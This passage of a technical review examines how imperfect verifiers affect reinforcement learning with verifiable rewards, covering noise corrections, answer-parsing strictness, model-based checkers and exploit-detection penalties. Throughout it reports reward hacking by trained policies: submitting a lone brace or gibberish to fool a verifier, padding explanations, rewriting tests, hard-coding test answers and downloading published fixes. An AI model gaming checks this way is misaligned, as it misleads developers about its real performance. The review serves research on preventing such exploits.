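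DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has a penalty that rises as a response nears the length limit. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran it with a buffer of 2,048 tokens and a maximum penalty of 1, so a right answer that ends 1,024 tokens before the limit earns 0.5, and one that only just fits earns 0, the same as a short wrong answer. The policy loses part of the reward before it loses all of it, but it also learns to avoid problems that need long solutions.

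### Whether random errors change the destination

Counting uncertain verdicts as passes adds false positives, and counting them as failures adds false negatives. If these errors are random, the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts what they do to training. It follows in three steps, with $p$ again standing for the probability of a wrong response:

1. A right response earns J more than a wrong one on average. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the gap in advantage $J/\sigma$.
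2. An update lowers the log-odds of a wrong response in proportion to this gap times $p(1-p)$, because training needs both kinds of response to compare.
3. Converting log-odds into a probability brings in $p(1-p)$ again, which is why the equation contains $p^2(1-p)^2$.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. Late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining errors to a quarter if the verifier never rejects correct responses, but only to a half if it sometimes does.

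The equation also extends to a policy with several correct and several wrong approaches. The most common correct approach gradually displaces the other correct ones, while the wrong approaches become rarer and approach equal frequency. An exploit would break this pattern because the verifier would no longer score all wrong approaches alike.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They flipped the verdicts of a full test suite at random, independently for each response. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs.

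| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation contributed. A worsening model may write longer responses, and the training code gave truncated responses a score of zero, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

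These runs were too short to test the claim about where training ends up, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about longer runs. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a less favourable result from training two small Qwen models on GSM8K with artificial noise. The gap in accuracy persisted as the number of responses per prompt grew. This is evidence against the idea that more computation can compensate for a bad verifier, though extra responses per prompt are not the same as a longer run.

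The two studies also differ on which error is worse. False positives did more damage on the Python problems, and false negatives did more on GSM8K. The equation may explain why. At J = 0.3 and the Python model's starting accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. Groups of eight would shrink this advantage, because most of them would contain no accepted response. Once the policy solves more than half the problems, learning should be faster with only false positives. GSM8K is an easier benchmark, so its runs may have spent more time in that range.

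With a KL penalty, even random noise changes the final policy. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the effect of the reward balances the KL penalty, and a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward. By the formula for the KL optimum, a policy that starts at 10% accuracy with $\beta = 0.2$ ends at 94% with a perfect verifier but at 58% with J = 0.5.

### Corrections for known error rates

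If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, a formula can restore the correct average reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, take it from research on mislabelled training data. With a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, a verdict $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1 becomes

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

The denominator, J, is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. If those rates are 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted response earns 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give, but individual rewards become extreme when J is small.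 With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, J is 0.1, so an accepted response earns 6 and a rejected one earns −4.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. They also derive a forward correction, which makes the average update point in the right direction and needs only the false-negative rate. These weights have that property:

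$$w = \begin{cases} \rho^- & \text{if the verifier accepts} \\ -(1-\rho^-) & \text{if the verifier rejects} \end{cases}$$

With the same rates as before, acceptance has a weight of +0.2 and rejection −0.8. A right response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. On average, training therefore pushes wrong responses down and does not push right ones in either direction. The false-positive rate affects only how strongly wrong responses are pushed down.

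GRPO's normalization would cancel both corrections, just as it cancels a cap. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply them after normalizing. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

Without the division, subtracting the mean still removes the shift, so the backward correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. At J = 0.7, each advantage grows by 43%. This amounts to a higher learning rate and a relatively weaker KL penalty. It can recover accuracy lost to the noise, but it doesn't change which responses are favoured.

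### Estimates and measured gains

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the two rates by setting aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, altering the numbers in half of the correct answers and counting a reward model's mistakes. This gave them about 747 right and 747 wrong answers, which was enough to bound the relative error in J at 18% to 24% for their two reward models.

Estimates from altered answers may not hold for a policy's own mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the altered answers and 61% of the right ones. In the measurements by Tao and colleagues, the threshold that accepted a similar share of right responses also accepted 18.1% of wrong ones. Their problems were harder, and their wrong responses came from real models, whose mistakes tend to look more plausible than a changed digit.

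Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 30 of 100 responses, and the verifier judges one of seven sampled rejected responses to be correct. Then about 10 of the 70 rejected responses were correct, and the false-negative rate is 10/40, or 25%, if the checker has no false positives.

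On GSM8K, the correction without the division raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two small policies and two reward models. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. In a test with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, 59.8% without it, and 65.7% with a perfect verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but larger effective steps or a weaker KL penalty could also explain the result. A run with a perfect verifier and equally enlarged advantages would help settle the question.

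Their results with the division are harder to trust. The full correction raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. They also tried correcting the reward and then dividing by its own standard deviation, which should give the same advantages as no correction. But accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The fall looks more like chance variation between runs than confirmation that the variance adjustment is necessary, which is how they read it. It is also larger than either gain from the full correction.

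Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the corrections by Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

### Errors that repeat

Both corrections assume that an error depends only on whether the response is right, but real errors often recur on the same question or response. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a leaky test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear.

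Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys taken from the policy's own earlier mistakes. In the test with half the keys wrong, they gave the correction the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. None of the five GRPO variants, including the forward correction, improved on plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained on clean keys.

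On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong one, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive for the dataset as a whole. A correction that uses the same rates for every question cannot reverse the sign for only the questions with wrong keys. Such keys are also easy for the policy to match. When all the keys were wrong, its average reward was 149% higher than with clean keys.

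The same held for natural errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples that translate questions into database queries and fixed 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the fixed ones. With the forward correction, the gap was still 5.1% to 16.3%.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, change the suspect keys instead. Wrong keys that the policy never matches only waste samples, but the policy learns those it sometimes matches. Their method replaces a key with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and has also been the most common one over past rounds. When half the keys were wrong and never matched by the policy, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. The average gains over all noise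 levels were smaller, at 3.6 points for unmatched keys and 3.9 for matched ones. The method assumes that training on correctly labelled questions helps the policy answer the others correctly, but a wrong answer that steadily became more common would also meet both conditions.

The noise corrections do worse on exploits. The corrected reward depends only on the verdict, so an accepted exploit still gets the same reward as an accepted honest solution. On the example prompt, J falls from 0.98 to 0.33 as the exploit grows from 2% to 60% of responses. If the developer keeps the backward correction up to date, its multiplier rises from 1.02 to 3, at which point each update reinforces the exploit about three times as strongly as without it. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

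### Adding a second check

Tao and colleagues combine a rule-based checker with a learned score in a method called HERO. Within each group, it separates accepted from rejected responses and rescales the learned scores in each set to a value $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -a + 2as & \text{if the rule rejects} \\ 1 - b + 2bs & \text{if the rule accepts} \end{cases}$$

If $a + b$ is less than 1, every accepted response earns more than every rejected one. In the earlier group of eight, with $a = b = 0.1$ and the uncertain response counted as rejected, that response earns 0.1 if it has the highest learned score of the five rejected responses. Its advantage is then about −0.28 instead of −0.375, so it is penalized less than rejected responses with lower learned scores.

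The learned score can also separate an exploit from an honest solution when the rule accepts both, which no function of the verdict can do. This helps only if the reward model scores the exploit lower. When the rule rejects all eight responses, only the learned score varies, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation undoes any scaling by $a$. If the scores are evenly spread, the top response gets an advantage of about +1.5 however small $a$ is. Tao and colleagues count this as a benefit because the policy would otherwise learn nothing from such groups, but it also lets the policy exploit the reward model on hard prompts.

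HERO also multiplies the reward by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger for prompts whose learned scores vary more. The weight has an effect only if the code applies it after GRPO's normalization or leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

On tasks with answers that are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 when trained with the rule alone, and 54.6 when trained with the reward model alone. The rule left room for improvement because rule-based checkers miss many right answers. In the test on 750 responses, three such checkers recognized between 10.1% and 68.4% of them.

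*TinyV* presents a narrower remedy for the same weakness, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model can overrule a rule-based checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, the underlying audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Rechecking added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer.

The small model's false-positive rate is unreported. This rate matters most on hard prompts, where nearly all the responses the model rechecks are wrong. On the example prompt, 88% of responses fail. If the second check wrongly accepted 5% of those, another 4.4% of all responses would pass, more than twice the exploit's initial 2%. A policy that learned what triggers these mistakes could trigger them more often.

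## Rejecting ambiguous answers or parsing them leniently

Gupta and Joshi report that right answers rejected by a rule-based checker usually differ from the answer key only in language, format or notation. A more lenient checker could accept many of these answers without a second model, but it would also accept more text that only resembles a right answer.

An answer checker locates the final answer in the response, extracts it, normalizes the text and tests whether the result is equivalent to the answer key. A developer can make some of these steps strict and others lenient.

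### From response to verdict

A strict checker requires exactly one box command and compares its contents with the answer key character by character. A lenient checker takes the last box, or the last number in the text if there is no box, and compares values, so 0.5 matches a key of 1/2. A mixed checker requires exactly one box but compares values.

| Response | Strict | Lenient | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
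| `\boxed{1/2}` | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `\boxed{0.5}` | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| `\boxed{1/2.}` | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "The probability is 0.5", no box | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| `\boxed{1/4}`, later `\boxed{1/2}` | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| "It is 1/3. A rough guess was 0.5", no box | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The first four responses are right and the last is wrong. The response with two boxes is ambiguous, because 1/4 could be an intermediate result or a first guess. The strict checker rejects three right answers, and the lenient checker accepts the wrong one. The mixed checker rejects one right answer, but the policy can learn to avoid this by boxing its answer.

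**Locating the answer.** *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends an extractor that returns an answer only if it finds exactly one box. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the last box. If there is no box, it takes whatever follows "final answer" or, failing that, "answer". Taking the last box lets a policy box its intermediate results but still allows it only one guess. A checker that accepts a match anywhere in the text allows as many guesses as fit in the response.

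Ray's loosest checker took the first number anywhere in the response and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, and the last step, tightening the numerical tolerance, removed the rest. He also found that Math-Verify, a widely used library, accepted all ten test responses in which the right value appeared only in the prose. These count as wrong under his format rules, though a human grader might accept some of them. The stricter checker he tried instead could parse fewer responses, but on these simple arithmetic problems it still accepted all 40 right ones.

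Checkers can fail to extract an answer that contains braces, such as the fraction in `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. The textbook's search pattern allows no braces inside the box, so it finds nothing there, while Verma's code counts opening and closing braces and reads the whole fraction. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, examined five checkers and found that one could read $a^2$ as $a$. A checker that misreads only the response this way rejects a correct answer, and one that also misreads the answer key would accept $a^3$ in place of $a^2$.

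**Normalizing the answer** removes differences that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested this step by rewriting 4,990 answer keys in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Of the four configurations tested, a simple string normalizer accepted the most rewrites, 95.2%. Two configurations of Math-Verify accepted 79.9% and 53.8%, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

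Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop or line break after the answer, caused 93.0% of the errors in the better Math-Verify configuration. The share is high partly because half of the test's rewrites were of this kind, but the error rate on them was also far higher, at 37.2% compared with about 3% on the others. Removing a trailing full stop almost never makes a wrong answer look right, so leniency here carries little risk.

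The fourth configuration, which used the SymPy algebra library, returned no verdict for 12.7% of the rewrites and judged the rest correctly. If the training code scores a crash as a failure, each missing verdict becomes a false negative.

**Testing equivalence.** Comparing strings fails when the key is "1/2" and the response has "0.5". The string normalizer that did best overall still rejected 25.4% of rewrites that switched between fractions and decimals. Comparing numbers requires a tolerance, and the SymPy configuration's tolerance let it accept answers off by one when the key was 10,000 or more. The other three rejected all such answers.

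Narrowing the tolerance can hurt training. When Egashira and colleagues halved their near-miss interval so that it accepted errors in only one direction, the initial false-positive rate fell, but training went worse, especially for the OLMo model. They suggest that the one-sided interval pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

The Skywork checker extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with Math-Verify and compares the resulting string with the answer key. If the two differ, it runs Math-Verify's equivalence test, first wrapping the key in a box because parsing a bare key can change the expression. He et al. warn that the checker can still fail on unusual formats and on problems with several answers.

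### The case for refusing to guess

A parser that always returns an answer can hide a serious fault in an evaluation. Verma describes a model that used all 512 of its allowed tokens on reasoning before it could give a boxed answer. The parser then took an intermediate number as the answer, so the model seemed bad at arithmetic. After Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned off the long reasoning and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% on grade-school problems and the base model 89.5%. Verma treats that one-point difference as noise because the test had only 200 questions.

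The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parser because three settings changed at once. It does show why a high extraction rate is a poor measure of quality. A parser that takes the last number extracts something from nearly every response, including unfinished ones, while a strict parser shows how many responses never reached an answer.

If a lenient parser accepts a truncated response because its last number happens to be right, the policy earns reward in training for scattering plausible numbers through its text. Reading only the boxed answer removes that reward.

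Some developers give a separate reward for using the right format, which reintroduces the problem. The textbook's sample code gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.3 for an answer it can extract and 0.2 for containing the word "Step" or "Therefore", so a wrong answer can score 0.5. On a hard prompt where every answer is wrong, only the format points vary, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes those differences count as much as differences in correctness would. Verma warns of runs in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, and recommends multiplying the format reward by correctness so that wrong answers get no format reward.

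### What rejected right answers cost

Strict parsing can also train a model away from correct answers. Suppose two of the eight responses in a group are correct, one written "1/2" and the other "0.5", and the checker accepts only "1/2". GRPO gives the accepted response an advantage of +2.65 and every other response −0.38, so it discourages the "0.5" response as strongly as each of the six wrong ones. If the only correct response is written "0.5", all eight rewards are zero and the group provides no training signal.

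Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens with real responses. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The table shows the share of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct responses that two rule-based checkers accepted.

| Dataset | Mainly string matching | Math-Verify |
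|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that either checker accepted were right. The losses were largest on harder mathematics and on science, where answers take more varied forms, and they grew as the models that wrote the responses became stronger.

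The policy can adapt to some of these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one policy that learned to append a box so that Math-Verify would read its answer, and another that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. The added box is harmless, and a short period of supervised training on the format would have taught it sooner, but the switch to Chinese was an unwanted change in the model's behaviour.

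The policy can't adapt to some other errors. One question in Huang and colleagues' data asks for an angle without indicating the unit. Its key is $\pi/4$, and the checker rejects 45°. Another key is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four items from $n$, and the checker rejects the equivalent $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. A policy can learn a format rule because it is the same for every question, but it can't learn the notation of a key it never sees. This is a good reason to be more lenient about equivalence than about format.

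When Huang and colleagues let a small model reconsider answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the trained policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. A similar combination raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 41.4 to 45.0, a gain of only about seven correct answers.

### When a model tests equivalence

A language model is an attractive final step in checking answers because it can recognize that 45° equals $\pi/4$, but it can also accept meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge equivalence and used it to recheck the answers that Math-Verify rejected. On a fixed set of responses from DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned and original models gave almost the same results.

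| Second check, combined with Math-Verify | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Best benchmark average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| Original model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |

During training with the fine-tuned verifier, its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's until about step 450. Then it rose sharply, and GPT-4o's score later collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long strings of gibberish as its answer. The two scores also diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science data, where the trained policy ended below the untrained one, at 35.9 against 36.4.

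The fixed test did not predict this, because ordinary responses rarely contain a lone brace. When the researchers tested for such exploits directly, the fine-tuned model accepted answers made of empty symbols 29.5% of the time and the original model 23.6%, yet the policy never exploited the original model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the exploit. Chance may also have played a part, since the two acceptance rates are close.

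xVerify-3B, a verifier that returned its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did much better. In the main tests, it accepted at most 1.1% of any kind of exploit. In a training run of about 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The researchers argue that exploits can steer written reasoning, such as when a submitted answer begins by asserting that it is correct. This is plausible, but the training evidence comes from one run with one such verifier.

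### Training against an exact true reward

GPT-4o can also misjudge answers, so the gap between its score and the verifier's is only an estimate. Arunkumar and colleagues removed that uncertainty in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where the policy had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request.

Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, with 124,416 possible combinations. The researchers test whether a set of cited features determines the decision by holding those features fixed and running the program on every combination of the others. The set is sufficient if the decision never changes, and also minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

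The true reward is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus small penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall is the largest share of any one such set that the explanation covers. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it 1.00.

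The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps, in groups of eight. They also measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The policy's true reward on 96 unseen cases was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Pairs misranked | Steps with no update | Final true reward |
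|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that cited features are sufficient | 20.9% | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 19.3% | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45.3% | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of citations at random | 8.0% | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 19.2% | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 35.1% | 0 | 0.641 |
| Uses a program with one rule missing | 6.6% | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
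| Can't tell related features apart | 3.6% | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the citations | 9.0% | 26 | 0.865 |

The policy learned the padding described earlier when it was trained against the sufficiency and recall verifiers. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on unseen cases reached 0.940. The explanations didn't get longer, so a length check would have missed the padding. A checker that searches the whole response for the right number has the same flaw, because adding material can raise the score but never lower it.

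The verifier that checked only the decision caused a different failure. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so the rewards saturated, 137 of 150 steps produced no update, and the policy learned almost nothing about giving good reasons. The verifier with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

The researchers summarize the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, as

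$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the share of misranked pairs and $u$ is the share of steps that produced an update. The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low, a ratio of about 2.3. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204.

Overscoring was worse per update, but this ratio doesn't mean it did more damage over a whole run, because saturation left fewer updates. The sufficiency verifier and the verifier that misread 15% of citations misranked about the same share of pairs. They also did almost the same damage, at 0.204 and 0.232 for the first and 0.193 and 0.223 for the second, although the sufficiency verifier did it with only 55% to 66% of the updates.

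The damage was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment in different software with two models. All ten sufficiency runs lost true reward, but the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters didn't explain the gap. The ratio between overscoring and underscoring was 3.2 in the repeat, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the asymmetry is better supported than its size.

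Training the weaker model longer before reinforcement learning did increase the damage, from 0.017 to 0.087. The extra training had raised the model's starting reward from 0.672 to 0.764, so apparently a policy needs some skill at the task before it can exploit this verifier.

The model also padded its explanations on real access-control policies it had never seen. Its explanations there had the highest average F1 of any model tested, 0.779, because citing almost every feature gave near-perfect recall with little loss of precision. On those tasks, even the exact reward would have favoured some padding.

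### Which error costs more

The evidence seems to conflict on which kind of random error does more harm. False positives were more harmful than false negatives in the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, but less harmful in an experiment on GSM8K. Which kind is worse probably depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Arunkumar and colleagues studied errors that a policy can learn to cause, which is a separate question.

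When errors are systematic, false positives tend to become more common during training and false negatives less common, because the policy learns what earns reward. Parser errors are nearly always systematic, because a parser reads the same text the same way each time. Zhang notes that one of the studies that found RLVR tolerant of random errors also warns that real verifiers have persistent biases.

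Suppose a strict checker accepts 86% of right answers and no wrong ones, giving a J of 0.86. A lenient checker accepts 97% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, giving a J of 0.94. If the lenient checker's false positives are random, it is the better choice. But if they occur because it accepts any lone brace, the policy can learn to submit one whenever it would otherwise fail, which pushes the false-positive rate toward 100% and J toward −0.03.

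Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement in which some researchers advise developers to maximize J and others advise them to put precision first. Putting precision first is the better default for a parser, because a parser's false positives follow a pattern. It is no longer good advice when a strict parser rejects right answers that the policy can't rewrite into an accepted form. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which false negatives across a whole domain caused a plateau, as an exploit can.

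### Strict format, lenient equivalence

A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by enforcing the rules the policy can follow and being lenient about the rest. In Verma's recipe, the prompt and supervised training teach the model to box its answer. The recipe scores a response with no box or more than one as unparseable, then compares the boxed contents by value, so it rejects a number that appears only in the prose but accepts 0.5 for 1/2. The Skywork checker follows a similar order.

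*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on models that work with images and text, extends this to answers in words. Its checkers share code for extracting a boxed answer and matching it exactly. If the exact match fails for a textual answer to a question about a chart, a language model judges whether the answer is equivalent. The developers recommend unit tests for each domain's checker, based on the responses the policy produces in that domain.

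A strict answer format doesn't stop wrong answers from being rewarded if the verifier's comparison is weak. Moya and colleagues required exactly one "Final answer:" field, on the last nonempty line, containing exactly 12 digits. But their verifier checked only the last two digits, so a wrong answer in the required format could still earn the full reward. The lone brace in Huang and colleagues' experiment was also submitted where the checker expected an answer.

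After the format check, another rule could require the extracted text to parse as a mathematical expression before a model tests it for equivalence. A lone brace and most gibberish would fail, while 45° and $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ would pass if the parser supports their notation. To exploit the model, the policy would then have to produce a well-formed wrong answer that the model accepts. Such answers may exist, but a developer can search for them before training by changing the values of answer keys, as *Where the Verifier Fails* did with its off-by-one answers.

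## Penalties triggered by a separate detector of exploits

A separate detector can distinguish an exploit the verifier accepted from an honest solution if it uses evidence the verifier doesn't use, such as whether a program replaced its own tests. The training code then deducts reward from any solution the detector flags, so an exploit can rank below an honest solution that got the same verdict. Moya and colleagues proved that verdicts alone can't guarantee a successful defence, but their proof doesn't apply here because the detector adds information that the verdicts don't contain.

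A better test wouldn't catch some exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that had to repair software from a bug report but downloaded the published fix instead. The fix is correct, so it should pass any test, and only the agent's actions reveal the exploit.

A detector can be a rule that compares files with their originals, a judge model that reads the response, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

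### How large the penalty must be

Let $D$ be 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The reward becomes

$$r' = r - pD$$

where $p$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and the detector examines only responses that passed. If it flags a fraction $d$ of exploits and a fraction $f$ of honest solutions, an exploit earns $1-pd$ on average and an honest solution earns $1-pf$. The exploit therefore ranks below an honest solution whenever $d$ exceeds $f$, however small the penalty. It ranks below a failure only when $pd$ exceeds 1.

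The penalty also has an upper limit. If $pf$ exceeds 1, false alarms push honest solutions below failures too, so $p$ should lie between $1/d$ and $1/f$. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this range is 1.25 to 20.

| Penalty $p$ | Exploit | Honest solution | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.975 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | 0.925 | 0 |

On hard prompts, a penalty that only makes an exploit earn less than an honest solution isn't enough, because the policy can't produce an honest solution at will. On the example prompt, an honest attempt succeeds about one time in ten, so with a penalty of 1 it earns about 0.095 on average, while an exploit earns 0.20. With a penalty of 1.5, an exploit earns less than even an honest attempt that is certain to fail.

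GRPO makes the threshold sharper. If a group of eight contains one caught exploit and seven failures, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 at any penalty below 1, zero at a penalty of 1 and −2.65 at any penalty above 1. Li and colleagues also show that scoring a caught exploit the same as a failure only stops training from reinforcing it, while scoring it lower than a failure makes training discourage it.

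### An exact detector in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties triggered by a detector that makes no mistakes. In its environment, the model can edit both the file that states the arithmetic problem and the file that tests the answer. An exploit has to change one of those files in a forbidden way, so comparing both files with the originals catches every exploit.

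To find out where the exploit came from, they first trained eight open models with RLVR alone, and only two learned to cheat. They collected solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not cheated without these demonstrations, but after fine-tuning on them and then RLVR, it cheated in 96.3% of its responses. Llama-3.1-8B did not cheat even after fine-tuning on them. In a further experiment with 2,000 demonstrations, raising the share of exploits from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating start earlier.

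The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a judge model was used to find solutions that hard-coded the answers to visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share that hard-coded answers rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. The judge's labels showed only moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is large.

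The researchers then tried several remedies on this model. A caught exploit earned a reward of $1-p$, where the penalty $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Other runs used prompts that forbade editing the tests, or inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to use the exploit and removes that instruction afterwards. They also removed the cheating demonstrations before fine-tuning, then repeated the RLVR run.

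All of these brought cheating below 20%, but they affected honest work very differently. The true reward fell to zero with the stricter prompt and settled near 0.4 with the milder one. A low cheating rate alone is therefore weak evidence of success, because a policy that never passes also has a cheating rate of zero. Under the penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving. It was highest, at about 0.78, after training on clean demonstrations.

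Every penalty was below 1, so a caught exploit still earned more than a failure. The penalties probably worked because honest attempts succeeded often enough to earn more on average than exploits. With a perfect detector and a penalty of $p$, this happens when an honest attempt's probability of success is greater than $1-p$. The success rate must be above 75% at a penalty of 0.25 but only above 25% at a penalty of 0.75, which fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. On tasks the policy rarely solves, exploits would still earn more on average under any of these penalties.

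Khalifa and colleagues describe a penalty of 1 as a more demanding option that needs a full check of correctness. In this environment, the penalty wouldn't need that check, because comparing the files already identifies every wrong response that passes. Subtracting 1 from the rewards for those responses would reproduce the true reward exactly.

Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on problems that were not used in training. The trained model's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

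### A rebound after failed exploits

A detector can give a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a score based on the policy's activations. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems and let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.

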